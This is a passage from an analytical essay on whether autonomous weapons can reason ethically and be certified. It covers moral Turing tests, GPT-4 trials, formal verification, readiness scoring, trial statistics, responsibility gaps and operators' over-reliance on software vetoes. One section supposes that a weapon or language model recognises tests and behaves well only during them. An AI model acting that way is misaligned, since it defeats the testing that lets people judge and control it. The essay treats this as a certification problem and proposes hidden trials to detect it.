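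Other findings would lower the assessment, even for written problems. Libert and colleagues describe two explanations for the instability they found. A model may have a settled policy that odd wordings partly hide, in which case better training could bring it out. Or it may have no settled policy, and its choice may always depend on the wording. If researchers confirmed the second explanation, a language model's apparent weighing of reasons would be much closer to imitation, and the explicit grade would be hard to defend.

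## Moral Turing tests and other ways to certify a weapon

Before an army could rely on a weapon's moral judgement, somebody would have to certify that it was good enough. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a test for moral machines in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* in 2000, long before any machine could have taken it. In his interview with the Austrian Ministry of Defence, Allen recalls that he had mostly worked on animal cognition, not ethics, so he took his ideas to Varner, an ethicist.

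### From conversation to conduct

In Turing's original test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Allen, Varner and Zinser's moral Turing test limits the conversation to morality. The test is attractive because the judges do not have to agree on a moral theory first. However, it rewards talking well about morality, and someone who speaks wisely about honesty can still cheat his business partner.

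Allen, Varner and Zinser also described a version of the moral Turing test in which judges compare actions. The judges read pairs of descriptions, one of a person's action and one of a machine's, that leave out every detail that would identify the machine. The machine passes if the judges cannot pick it out. But they noticed that a machine could fail this test by behaving too well. If soldiers sometimes shoot in panic and a drone never does, judges may learn to spot the drone by its restraint.

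In the comparative moral Turing test, judges say whether a human or a machine acted less morally. The machine passes unless they choose it significantly more often than the human.

Allen, Varner and Zinser saw problems with this version too. People often behave badly, so matching them may be too low a standard. The test also adds up the comparisons, which lets good conduct in most cases make up for terrible conduct in a few. Suppose judges compare a drone with an officer in 100 missions. They think the officer acted less morally in 60, see no difference in 37, and think the drone acted less morally in 3, because it bombed a hospital each time. The drone passes easily. A stricter rule would fail any machine that judges thought worse in even one comparison. But if the officer had bombed the same three hospitals, the drone would pass under the stricter rule too.

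Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that even the revised test relies on descriptions, whereas morality is mainly about what an agent does. Testers could partly answer this by flying the drone and describing what it did, but they would still have to choose which details to include. "Destroyed an enemy convoy; one civilian vehicle damaged" and "killed a taxi driver to destroy three trucks" could describe the same attack, and judges might rate them very differently. Recordings of the attack would leave testers fewer such choices.

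### A test for military robots

In *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test*, Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015) want robots to outperform people, because a machine that only matched us would be as fallible as we are. They think the comparative test could help engineers assess risk, but call passing it only "one early step" towards an artificial moral agent. A machine could pass by reasoning well about moral rules, but in their view a real ethical decision-maker must also be free to put its own interests ahead of those rules.

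Anne Gerdes has also proposed a Moral Military Turing Test for lethal robots. She used it to start a discussion of how engineers might program morality into a weapon. She thought the most promising approach was a hybrid of programmed principles and learning, though she doubted that a computer could have what Aristotle called *phronesis*, the practical wisdom to see what a situation requires.

Gerdes did not think that passing her test was enough to permit deploying a robot. She accepted that soldiers grow attached to their robots and may sometimes have good reasons to prefer one to a human comrade, but questioned whether this supports giving robots lethal autonomy. She thought people and machines might share moral responsibility in some areas of life, but argued that in war we must be able to hold individuals responsible, because otherwise we fail to acknowledge the dignity of the victims.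 A robot could score perfectly on her test without meeting that condition.

### GPT-4 against the undergraduates

The test remained a thought experiment for more than twenty years. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) then ran what they believed was its first systematic trial, reported in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They surveyed 299 adults, chosen to represent the US population, and analysed the answers of the 286 who passed their attention checks.

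The participants read ten pairs of short passages, each pair explaining why an act was or was not wrong. Five of the acts were moral offences, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. A student had written one passage in each pair, and GPT-4 had written the other. The researchers picked the best answers from a class of 68 undergraduates but took the first answer GPT-4 gave.

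Participants first compared the passages without knowing that a computer had written any of them. Only seven guessed that an AI was involved. The lead for each quality in the table is the number of pairs in which a participant preferred GPT-4's passage, minus the number in which a participant preferred the student's.

| Quality | GPT-4's average lead over ten pairs |
|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.96 |
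| Rational | 2.40 |
| The participant agrees with it | 2.10 |
| Trustworthy | 1.54 |
| Morally virtuous | 1.17 |
| Fair | 1.12 |
| Written by a better person | 1.08 |
| Compassionate | −0.01 |

The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked them which one. Participants chose correctly about 71 per cent of the time across the ten pairs. They did best on a case about trying on a shirt in a shop (82 per cent) and worst on one about setting a fire (58 per cent), a result too close to chance to rule out guessing.

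GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the one in which participants tried to tell machine from human, a combination Allen, Varner and Zinser had foreseen. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the quality of its answers may have revealed that it was a machine. Word choice and length are more mundane possible explanations. Seventy per cent of participants mentioned each, and GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters, against 324 for the students'.

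The trial provides almost no evidence about how a machine would act. GPT-4 had to justify verdicts on acts that most people already think wrong or rude. It did not have to choose anything, and nobody could ask it follow-up questions. Aharoni and colleagues apply to GPT-4 the old saying that psychopaths "know the words but not the music", and note that criminal psychopaths can also tell moral offences from breaches of convention.

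### Style and suspicion

A reply in the same journal, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes GPT-4's high ratings to its style. Aharoni and colleagues had already accepted that style and content are hard to separate, since readers judge a passage's meaning partly by its wording.

Researchers can try to hold style constant. In the pilot for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, participants compared GPT-4's advice with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's on twenty dilemmas from his *New York Times* column. The researchers first showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write more like him. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) found that a model could compete even with an expert, which is a harder comparison than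 with an undergraduate. They still measured only how expert the advice seemed to readers.

Readers' beliefs about a passage's source also matter. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two models of the GPT-3.5 family. Another 153 people then said whether they agreed with each answer and guessed who had written it, earning a small bonus for each correct guess. They guessed correctly 64 per cent of the time with the older model and 71 per cent with the newer one.

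In the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, participants agreed more often with the machines' answers than with the human ones. But they agreed less with answers they *believed* came from a machine, whoever had written them. They based those beliefs partly on typing errors, length and the use of "I". The models were several years old by the time the study appeared, so its detection rates are weak evidence about current models. But the bias came from the human judges, and it would distort a military version of the test too. An officer who distrusts drones might mark down any decision that looked like a drone's, so the judges would have to work from records that did not reveal the source.

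Agreement between a machine and its judges can also hide important errors. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment that compared ChatGPT models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The two sets of ratings were highly correlated, yet they differed clearly in 52 situations. A high correlation means only that the ratings rise and fall together. If a drone rated every attack as slightly less harmful than people did, it could rank them in the right order and still permit some that it should have blocked.

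The wording of a question can matter just as much. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that language models tend to answer "no" more often than "yes", even when two questions describe logically identical situations. If testers always asked a weapon's software "Should the drone attack?", this bias would look like restraint. But it could kill people if the question used in service were "Should the drone hold its fire?", because "no" would then mean attacking.

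### Is passing enough?

The philosopher Einar Duenger Bohn nevertheless defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) as a good sufficiency test for whether an AI can act morally. On this view, a machine that passes acts morally, but one that fails might do so too. This avoids the problem of a machine that fails because it behaves too well to seem human. The philosopher and Turing scholar Diane Proudfoot objected in *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test*, and Bohn replied in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025).

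The case for a moral Turing test depends largely on why passing it is supposed to be enough. *The Turing Test*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes three readings of Turing's original test, including Proudfoot's, and each has a moral counterpart.

On the behaviourist reading, thinking is just behaving as if you think. If morality were the same, a drone that behaved morally in every possible situation would be acting morally by definition. But a test covers only some situations, so a drone could pass it and still behave badly in others.

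On the inductive reading of the Turing test, passing is evidence that a machine has whatever produces thought in people. A moral version of the test is therefore fallible, and its value depends on how well it rules out simpler ways of passing. The experiments with GPT-4 did not rule these out, because the length and polish of its answers could have raised its scores.

Proudfoot interprets the Turing test to mean that a machine thinks if we react to it in the imitation game as a thinking thing. Passing a similar moral test would be a poor reason to trust a weapon, because the result would depend on how people respond to the machine, and Aharoni and colleagues found that people respond warmly to a well-written paragraph.

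Even if Bohn is right, an army would also need to know whether a drone that can act morally will do so. Human soldiers can act morally, yet some commit war crimes, and a drone that passed a test of this ability might do the same. The test also wouldn't show whether the machine can itself be wronged, which is the subject of Sparrow's Turing Triage Test.

### Checking the reasoning instead

Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue in *Against the moral Turing test* that imitation is the wrong basis for certifying a machine. A machine can pass by deceiving its judges or by reaching acceptable answers through bad reasoning. It can also pass while behaving worse than it is able to, because it only has to look as good as a person. They propose verification instead, in which engineers would design the machine so that its decisions follow from norms it represents explicitly. People could inspect this decision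 process and use it to predict reliably how the machine will behave.

Arkin's ethical governor is close to a design that engineers could certify by proof rather than by testing. Suppose one of its rules forbids releasing a weapon if the statement "a hospital is inside the blast area" is true. Engineers could examine every path through the program and prove that no combination of inputs leads to a release while that statement is true. Even a thousand successful demonstrations could not prove this, because the next one might take a different path.

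With the proof, testers no longer need to test whether the drone obeys the rule. But the proof does not cover the camera software, which may fail to report a hospital, so they still need trials to measure how often that happens.

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm explain why no verified system could cover everything. They draw on the logician Arthur Prior, who wrote in 1949 that we could infer our true obligations automatically if we had complete knowledge of the situation and the relevant moral rules, but nobody has complete knowledge of either. They propose a robot that represents a limited situation as a branching tree of possible futures and reasons about which branch it ought to bring about. A drone over the convoy might compare a future in which it attacks at once with one in which it circles for another minute. Each future would branch again depending on whether the taxi drives away and whether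 the convoy escapes. If the designers never included a branch in which the convoy's soldiers surrender, the drone will not wait for a surrender, even if it reasons flawlessly over the tree. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm expect that it will always be possible to find a case outside a system's intended context in which it fails.

Verification also works much better for some designs than for others. A language model does not store its norms as separate statements that an engineer can read, so an army that insisted on verification would probably need something like the governor that could veto attacks the model proposed.

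### A score for readiness

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). It aims to measure how ethically difficult a future use of an autonomous system would be, and how ready a given system is for that use. Arkin and colleagues, from two universities and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, have proposed a scoring method under the programme. It assigns a weapon an autonomous readiness level for a particular use, so the same weapon could have different levels for different missions.

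Three assessments go into the score.

- Ethical difficulty: how demanding the mission is. The testers score this before any simulation begins.
- Ethical capability: what the weapon should be able to do, judging from its specifications, its design and the records of earlier tests. The testers also score this beforehand.
- Ethical activity: how the weapon behaves in simulation. A program generates many variants of the mission, and the testers record what the weapon detected, how it interpreted the context and how it reasoned about whether to attack.

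In the convoy case, one variant might move the taxi fifty metres, and another might put the hospital closer to the road. The difficulty and capability scores stay fixed across trials, while the activity score can change.

The evidence then goes into what Arkin and colleagues call an ethics knowledge graph. The graph's top claim is that the weapon acts ethically. Nobody can prove this directly, so the graph divides it into claims about the Defense Department's five principles for AI, which require systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It divides those into smaller claims until testers can check each one by observation. A branch for the convoy case might run from "the weapon is reliable" to "it does not attack hospitals" to "it detects marked hospitals inside the blast area", with the detection results from the simulation at the bottom.

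A graph that breaks a large claim about a weapon into smaller ones lets an inspector trace a score back to the evidence for it. A panel's verdict that a drone seemed moral would not allow this. The graph's weak points are the steps between claims, because every small claim can be true and the large one still false if somebody left a claim out. For example, a graph might have branches for hospitals, schools and surrender but none for a parked taxi. Every claim in it could be supported, and the drone could still kill the taxi's driver.

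The score has a number and sometimes a letter, for each of the five principles.

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The proposed use is illegal |
| 1 | It meets the minimum legal standard, as a military lawyer defines it |
| Above 1 | It improves on that minimum by increasing percentages |
| A | Double intention: it actively tries to reduce civilian harm |
| B | It enhances honour |
| C | It provides assurance about whether the war itself is just |
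| D | It can reason about context, to help soldiers with difficult choices |

The number mainly measures legal compliance. A landmine-clearing robot and a thoughtful officer could both meet a legal minimum, and the number would not reflect that only the officer understood why the law protects civilians. The letters go further, since a weapon that earned an A would do something the law does not require. But they too describe what a weapon can do without establishing that it acts from moral considerations, which is the difference between competence and performance. The letter D comes closest to a grade of moral agency, because reasoning about context is part of what Wallach and Allen mean by moral sensitivity. The letter C is the hardest to make sense of, because whether a war is just depends on the decisions of governments, and a simulated flight over a convoy could not settle that.

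A commander may find it more useful to know whether a drone complies with the law than whether it is a moral agent. She could learn something about the drone's nature from a moral agency score, but she also has to predict what it will do on a given mission. However, she might mistake a high compliance score for evidence of good judgement and send the drone into a situation that nobody simulated.

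Combining the marks could also be misleading. Suppose a proposed use gets 0 for one principle and 3 for the other four. The average is 2.4, well above the legal minimum, even though the use is illegal. The lowest mark would be a safer summary. Arkin and colleagues do not say how to combine the marks. They report no scores for any weapon and describe their graph as still under development, so the method is so far a proposal for how to certify a weapon, not evidence that any weapon should be certified.

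### Three thousand encounters

Testers have to decide how many trials are enough, however they judge a weapon's conduct. This is also true of proposals like Cummings's, in which people certify a weapon before anyone uses it. Suppose an army will accept a drone only if it attacks wrongfully in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. Each trial is one encounter in which the drone must either attack or hold its fire.

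If a drone's true rate of wrongful attacks is *p*, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A drone that is only just unacceptable, with *p* = 0.001, has a 90 per cent chance of getting through 100 trials, so a clean record over 100 trials shows very little. The testers want its chance to be no more than 5 per cent:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

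Testers need about 3,000 trials without a single wrongful attack to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that a drone's rate of wrongful attacks is below 1 in 1,000. The confidence level means that a drone with a rate of 1 in 1,000 or more would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of producing such a record. It does not mean that the tested drone has a 95 per cent chance of being acceptable.

| Rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
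|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 | about 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | about 63,000 |

Computers can run 3,000 simulated encounters quickly. A team staging them with real aircraft and actors on the ground would need 300 days at ten encounters a day. If the drone failed on day 200 and engineers changed its software, the team would have to restart the count, because the earlier encounters tested different software.

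The army also has to decide whether 1 in 1,000 is good enough. A fleet that barely met that standard would make almost 50 wrongful attacks in 50,000 encounters.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the testers write 30 basic scenes and use a program to produce 100 variants of each by changing the weather and the colour of the vehicles. If the drone's decision depends only on the basic scene, they have run 30 trials and repeated each 100 times. A clean record would then rule out only failure rates above about 9.5 per cent, since 0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05. Arkin and colleagues' scoring method depends on generating many variants of each mission, but the extra variants would add little information unless they differed in ways that could change the drone's decision.

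### Enemies who read the results

The trials must also represent the encounters the drone will meet in service, which the enemy partly controls in war. Suppose the drone's only serious flaw is that it mistakes minibuses with long pipes on the roof for rocket launchers. In the region where the army tests it, such a minibus appears in 1 of every 10,000 encounters. The drone has about a 74 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without attacking one (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). Its true failure rate there is far below 1 in 1,000, so the certificate is accurate when the army issues it.

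Suppose the enemy then discovers the flaw. A commander who wants pictures of dead civilians could pay minibus drivers to carry pipes along the roads the drone patrols. If 1 in 20 encounters now involves a minibus carrying pipes, the rate of wrongful attacks rises 500-fold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20, even though the drone is unchanged. More trials of the old kind would only have given a more precise estimate of the old rate.

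Testers can respond by hiring people to play the enemy and search for such flaws. This shows what a determined opponent could exploit, which may be more important than a failure rate. It does not yield a failure rate, because the people hired choose the scenes most likely to fool the drone. An army could also give each certificate an expiry date, withdraw it after any unexplained attack, and limit it to places where the enemy has little influence over who passes by. The 3,000 trials are much better evidence for use over the open sea than in a town.

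### Software that recognises a test

A different problem arises if the weapon behaves well because it is being tested, which can happen without any wish to deceive. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a learning system could acquire a similar habit by accident. If it lost points for shooting civilians in training, and every simulated training scene had unnaturally sharp shadows, it might learn to be careful only when the shadows were sharp.

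Language models have more information for detecting a test, because their training data includes a great deal of writing about how researchers test language models. Some can recognise a test from its wording. A tidy dilemma with a hospital on one side and a taxi on the other looks far more like an exam question than an ordinary patrol.

If the drone recognises every trial and is careful only then, 3,000 clean trials are no evidence of how it will behave in service, and more trials would not help. Partial recognition also weakens the evidence. If the drone recognises 90 per cent of the trials, only the other 300 are informative, and a clean record in those rules out a failure rate above 1 in 100, not 1 in 1,000. The testers would not know what share of the trials the drone had recognised, so they could not tell which failure rate they had ruled out.

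Verification helps with part of the problem. If engineers have proved that the governor blocks every attack near a reported hospital, the proof holds in service as well as in tests. But the proof does not help if the camera software reports hospitals less reliably in real pictures than in simulated ones.

Testers could check whether a weapon behaves differently in service than in simulation by hiding trials inside ordinary service. A drone on a routine patrol would carry a dummy warhead, and actors would stage an encounter with a taxi along its route. If the drone did worse there than in the simulator, the testers would have to discard the simulated record. If it did equally well, they could give the simulated trials more weight, but they would need about 300 hidden encounters without a failure just to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 on patrol.

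## Whether ethical reasoning in a weapon legitimizes delegating the killing

Moor distinguished being competent to decide from being fit to decide. A drone that has passed every test its army could devise might recognise the taxi beside the convoy, infer that a man is probably asleep inside, weigh his life against the value of the trucks, and reach the same verdict as a good military lawyer. Its commander may feel entitled to leave the decision to it, but good reasoning settles only part of whether the drone is fit to decide.

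### Competence, authority and someone who answers

Delegating a decision is legitimate only if three conditions hold. The recipient must be competent to make the decision. The recipient must also have authority to make it, given by someone entitled to delegate it. Finally, somebody must answer for the result, which means explaining it, accepting criticism and bearing the consequences if the decision was wrong.

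A person can have either good judgment or the authority to decide without having the other. A retired judge may be wiser than her successor, but she can no longer sentence anyone. He has had that authority since his first day, even if he is bad at the job.

In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman takes a similar distinction from Heather Roff. Whether a machine can carry out a task to a set standard is an empirical question, while whether anyone should authorise it to do so is a normative one. Schieman argues that responsibility stays with the people who delegate, and that they should recognise what the machine cannot do.

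| Condition | What good ethical reasoning contributes | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Sound verdicts, if the facts it receives are right | Reliable sensors, and certification for the place of use |
| Authority | A reason to grant it | A law or order from someone entitled to grant it |
| Someone who answers | A record of how the machine reached its verdict | A person or institution that accepts blame and makes amends |

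Competence is often a good reason to grant authority, but any permission to endanger the taxi driver has to come from humanitarian law and the commander's role under it. So far, the people who plan or decide on attacks have always carried the law's duties of precaution. A commander can't transfer those duties by acquiring better software, though states could agree to change who carries them.

A record of the weapon's reasons is also not enough, because someone still has to answer for the killing. Investigators may learn from a flight recorder exactly why an airliner crashed, but they still have to find out whether somebody neglected the engines, and the airline still has to answer to the victims' families.

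### Stopping an attack and starting one

Galliott and Scholz's proposed weapon can cancel an attack that a person has ordered but can never choose one. This veto is a different power from authorising attacks, even if the same software makes the decisions in both cases.

Giving a machine only a veto over strikes raises few problems of authority or answerability. An officer has already chosen the target and given the order, so others can ask her to justify it. The machine can kill only people whom a human has decided to attack, and nobody needs special authority to refrain from killing. Competence still matters, because cancelling a strike on a rocket launcher may cost lives in the town the launcher is about to hit.

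Software's accuracy at vetoing attacks is also poor evidence that it would be safe choosing targets itself. Suppose 10,000 vehicles drive through an area, 9,000 of which it would be unlawful to attack. An officer picks 1,000 to attack and is wrong about 50. If the software recognises 90 per cent of unlawful attacks, its veto stops 45 of those 50, leaving 5. If the army removed the officer and let the software judge all 10,000 vehicles with the same accuracy, the software would wrongly attack 900.

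The software would probably do better than that, because most civilian traffic is easier to recognise than the cases that fooled the officer. But the army could not learn how much better from the software's record as a veto, because the officer had removed almost all the civilian vehicles before they reached the software. An army that wants the software to authorise attacks therefore has to test it again for that purpose. It also has to find another source for the authority and answerability that the officer supplied.

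### When silence becomes permission

Software that vetoes an officer's strikes can come to authorise them in practice, even if the software itself never changes. At first the officer studies each target closely, and the software cancels a few of her orders. After six months without a bad strike, she starts to approve targets after a glance because she expects the software to catch her mistakes. Eventually she treats the absence of a veto as a sign that the attack is lawful, so the software's output determines who is killed, although the decision is still formally hers.

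People have deferred to machines in this way before, as the captains of ships near the Vincennes did to its Aegis system. An officer could also face the legal pressure that Wallach feared for doctors with an ethics adviser. If she held fire when the certified software had flagged no problem with firing, she would find it hard to explain why.

*Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (Leveringhaus 2022) uses a common classification in which an operator is "in the loop" if she decides on each use of force as it happens, and "on the loop" if she stands by and can override the weapon. An officer whose software can veto her decisions starts in the loop. Once she approves everything the software lets through, she is on the loop at best, because the software is in effect authorising each use of force and she can only veto it. If she has also stopped looking at the pictures, she is hard to distinguish from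 an officer who is out of the loop. Miller would accept some on-the-loop weapons under restrictive conditions but would prohibit weapons that leave people out of the loop altogether.

An army could test whether its officers have come to rely on the software's veto by occasionally showing them a false target, such as a recorded image of a school bus, with both the veto and the weapon disabled. If officers used to reject 95 per cent of these targets and now reject 60 per cent, they have left much of the judgement to the software. The army would then have to restore their attention, perhaps by giving them fewer targets an hour, or admit that the machine is authorising attacks and justify that.

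### The case for letting the machine decide

The main argument for letting a weapon that reasons well about ethics authorise attacks comes from Arkin, who argues that fewer people would die wrongly. Leveringhaus notes that the ethical objections to autonomous weapons attack the idea of autonomous force itself rather than engaging directly with this claim. If Arkin is right, keeping the decision in human hands would mean that more civilians die wrongly.

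The machine's record is a second advantage. After a soldier shoots someone at a checkpoint, investigators often have to rely on what frightened people remember. A drone with Arkin's governor could store the facts it received, the constraints it checked and the number the commander entered for the convoy's importance. If the taxi driver died because someone had entered level 2 for a few empty trucks, investigators could use the record to identify that person. This kind of ethical reasoning can therefore make it easier to find someone who should be held responsible.

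This works only if the record contains the actual causes of the decision, as the governor's record would. A language model's written explanation might not contain them, and investigators could then pursue the wrong person or nobody.

Supporters do not always think these advantages justify removing people. Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* suggests that it may become possible to train weapons to act with a moral compass, but adds that human oversight will still be needed. One of Leveringhaus's arguments gives a reason to want that oversight, which is that people can no longer revise the decision to kill once a machine applies the force. A reasoning drone could partly make up for this by aborting the attack if the convoy's soldiers put up their hands. But an officer may also change her mind when the facts have not changed, because she realises she should never have given the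 order. Leveringhaus does not think losing the chance to revise the decision is enough to make autonomous weapons morally repugnant, and artillery crews also cannot recall a shell after firing it.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In 2007 Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons could commit crimes that nobody would be to blame for. He imagined an aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has a reason, such as the burden of guarding prisoners, but not one that could justify killing them. It has not malfunctioned or misidentified the soldiers. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2023) reconstructs the argument.

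1. The machine cannot be morally responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and a machine cannot suffer.
2. In some cases, neither its programmers nor its commander could control or predict what it did, so it would be unjust to blame them, just as it would be unjust to blame parents for what their grown-up children do.
3. In those cases, nobody can justly be held responsible.
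4. A war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths of enemies.
5. Therefore, states must not use such weapons.

Matthias, a critic of Arkin's governor, described the general problem of learning machines in 2004. Sparrow applied it to war and concluded that states should prohibit the weapons.

Better ethical reasoning in a weapon can reduce the number of wrongful attacks for which nobody is at fault, yet increase their share of all wrongful attacks. Suppose a crude weapon makes 20 wrongful attacks a year, 15 of them because someone was careless in building or using it. A much better weapon makes 4, only 1 of them through carelessness. The number for which nobody is at fault falls from 5 to 3, but their share rises from a quarter to three-quarters. The commander who used the better weapon had good reason to trust it, which excuses her when it fails.

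Anyone who wants fewer such attacks should prefer the better weapon. But a family that loses someone to it is less likely to find anyone to blame.

### Who shares the blame

Schieman denies that there is a gap. He argues that if Sparrow's strict idea of an autonomous agent were right, no soldier would ever have acted autonomously, because soldiers pursue the ends of a political community and share responsibility with those who direct them. His main example is Steven Green, an American private in Iraq. Green and three other soldiers left their post to rape and murder a fourteen-year-old girl, and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. The army had waived his criminal record to let him enlist. Before the murders, he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill. Schieman holds Green's leaders morally to blame for keeping him on duty, without blaming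 Green any less.

On this view, a commander is similarly to blame if she sends out a machine she should know is unfit. The machine can't share the blame as Green did, so all of it falls on people. Schieman expects the burden on them to grow, because they will need more foresight and skill to use such weapons properly. But Green's leaders had plenty of warning, so his case supports blaming a commander who ignored a drone's bad test results but is much less help when the drone had an excellent record and gave no sign of trouble.

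Miller answers that politicians and commanders are responsible for the harm a weapon causes if they used it when they knew, or should have known, that it was unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators with the same knowledge are jointly responsible with them. Leveringhaus argues similarly that those who deploy the weapon know it may do something unforeseen and choose to expose other people to that risk.

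This reply is convincing for a reckless deployment. If the risk was small and reasonable, the reply shows that the commander is responsible for taking it, but not that she did wrong. Similarly, a surgeon whose patient dies in an operation that kills 1 in 1,000 owes the family an explanation, but they may have no grounds to blame her.

Leveringhaus also questions whether a killing is permissible only if someone can be held responsible for it. On one view, permissibility depends on whether the target is liable to attack because he threatens others. That could justify attacking the convoy's soldiers, whoever or whatever fires, but not the driver or soldiers who have surrendered, since they aren't liable to attack.

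Finally, Leveringhaus points out that states can answer for what happens in their wars. The United States compensated Afghan families after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base without permission and went on a shooting rampage that nobody had ordered. A state could likewise compensate the taxi driver's family without first proving that an individual was at fault.

### What the victims are owed

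Gerdes thinks the victims' dignity requires individuals whom we can hold responsible, and so would not think compensation was enough. A payment from a defence ministry helps support the driver's widow, but it doesn't give her an individual to hold responsible for his death.

If Gerdes means that every wrongful death needs a guilty individual, much of ordinary war fails her standard, because some deaths in war are accidents. A more modest version would require a named person to accept, before each mission, the duty to explain any wrongful death, submit to an inquiry and lose their command if the inquiry finds against them. A ship's captain is in a similar position, since he may have to answer for a grounding that happened while he was asleep.

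Armies could meet this demand, and Arkin's responsibility advisor already prompts someone to accept responsibility before a mission. But accepting responsibility would mean little if that person had no time to understand the weapon or no power to refuse to use it. Miller holds that the people who control such weapons must be morally responsible human beings in institutional roles designed to let them use their judgement. Without that requirement, an army could nominally satisfy the third condition by choosing a junior officer to take the blame.

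### Ethics as cover

Critics suspect that ethical software mainly helps armies and manufacturers make autonomous weapons acceptable. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who has long campaigned against these weapons, objects to describing machines in human terms such as "ethical" or "humane" because the words suggest abilities that the machines lack. The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that treating ethics as a technical problem narrows the debate about killing to questions that technology can answer. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, argues that people who promise accuracy confuse hitting a chosen target precisely with choosing the right one.

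Engineers could answer the part of Sharkey's complaint that is about labels by calling the governor a "constraint checker", but the other two objections would remain. If an army counts every man near a weapons truck as a fighter, a drone could apply the rule of distinction flawlessly to that category and still kill farmers. Miller writes that Israeli forces in Gaza seem to use AI targeting systems with a crude and extremely permissive version of proportionality, which can put tens of civilians at extreme risk for a single target. If he is right, software can apply a limit consistently and produce a record of compliance even when the limit is far too permissive.

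Ethical reasoning in a weapon can also provide cover by shifting blame. Kneer and Christen discuss the philosopher John Danaher's worry about "moral scapegoating", in which people who want someone to blame when no one is truly at fault may pick the wrong target. They separate such honest mistakes from deliberate manipulation, in which a manufacturer or an army encourages the public to blame the robot. An "ethical" drone would suit such manipulation well, since a spokesman could say that it had weighed the considerations and made a tragic choice.

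The critics' argument gives people a reason to distrust the word "ethical" until outsiders have seen the limits commanders set and how often the weapon kills civilians. It doesn't show that a particular drone reasons badly, because a weapon could save civilians and still serve as cover for a careless war.

### How people judge lethal machines

Whether ethical software makes delegating the killing look legitimate depends partly on how people respond to machines that kill. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2017) reports three surveys about a missile strike on a terrorist compound. Launching the strike would endanger a child, while cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. Each participant read about either a human drone pilot, an artificial intelligence or an autonomous drone. Seventy-two per cent of those who read about the AI were comfortable judging it morally, compared with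 only about half of those who read about the drone.

Those who were willing to judge the machines applied the same standard to all three agents, and more than 80 per cent said that the agent should launch. But they blamed the agents differently after learning what each had done. Malle and colleagues suggest that people make fewer excuses for machines because they less readily see them as part of a social structure. People can easily picture a pilot's superiors and orders, for example, and see her choice in that light. Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, add that people can imagine a human agent's experience of the decision but not a machine's. They conclude that people will accept machines' decisions only if the machines state their justifications.

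An early draft under the same title describes an experiment with 199 people recruited online. In the story, four miners are trapped in a runaway train. A repairman, or a repair robot, can save them by diverting the train so that it hits and kills a fifth miner, whose body slows it down. The draft compares the results with those of an earlier study in which the fifth miner's death was meant to be a side effect. The table gives the share of participants who called each choice morally wrong.

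| Version | Human acts | Human does nothing | Robot acts | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death as a side effect (earlier study) | 49% | 15% | 13% | 30% |
| Death as the means | 36% | 16% | 36% | 16% |

The figures in the second row are averages for the human and the robot together, since Scheutz and Malle found no difference between them. The taxi driver's death would be a side effect of bombing the convoy, so the first row is closer to his case. It suggests that people may be more willing to let a robot sacrifice someone than to let a person do it, but Scheutz and Malle warn that the earlier story was ambiguous about whether the death was a means. The answers also shifted enough with the order of the questions to make them weak support for any policy. When participants judged the robot first, 33 per cent called its intervention wrong, compared with 24 per cent of those who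 judged the human first.

### Does the commander escape blame?

Kneer and Christen tested Sparrow's case on 307 people: 103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. A general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. In half the versions of the story the pilot was human, and in the other half it was an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated the pilot's and the general's responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7.

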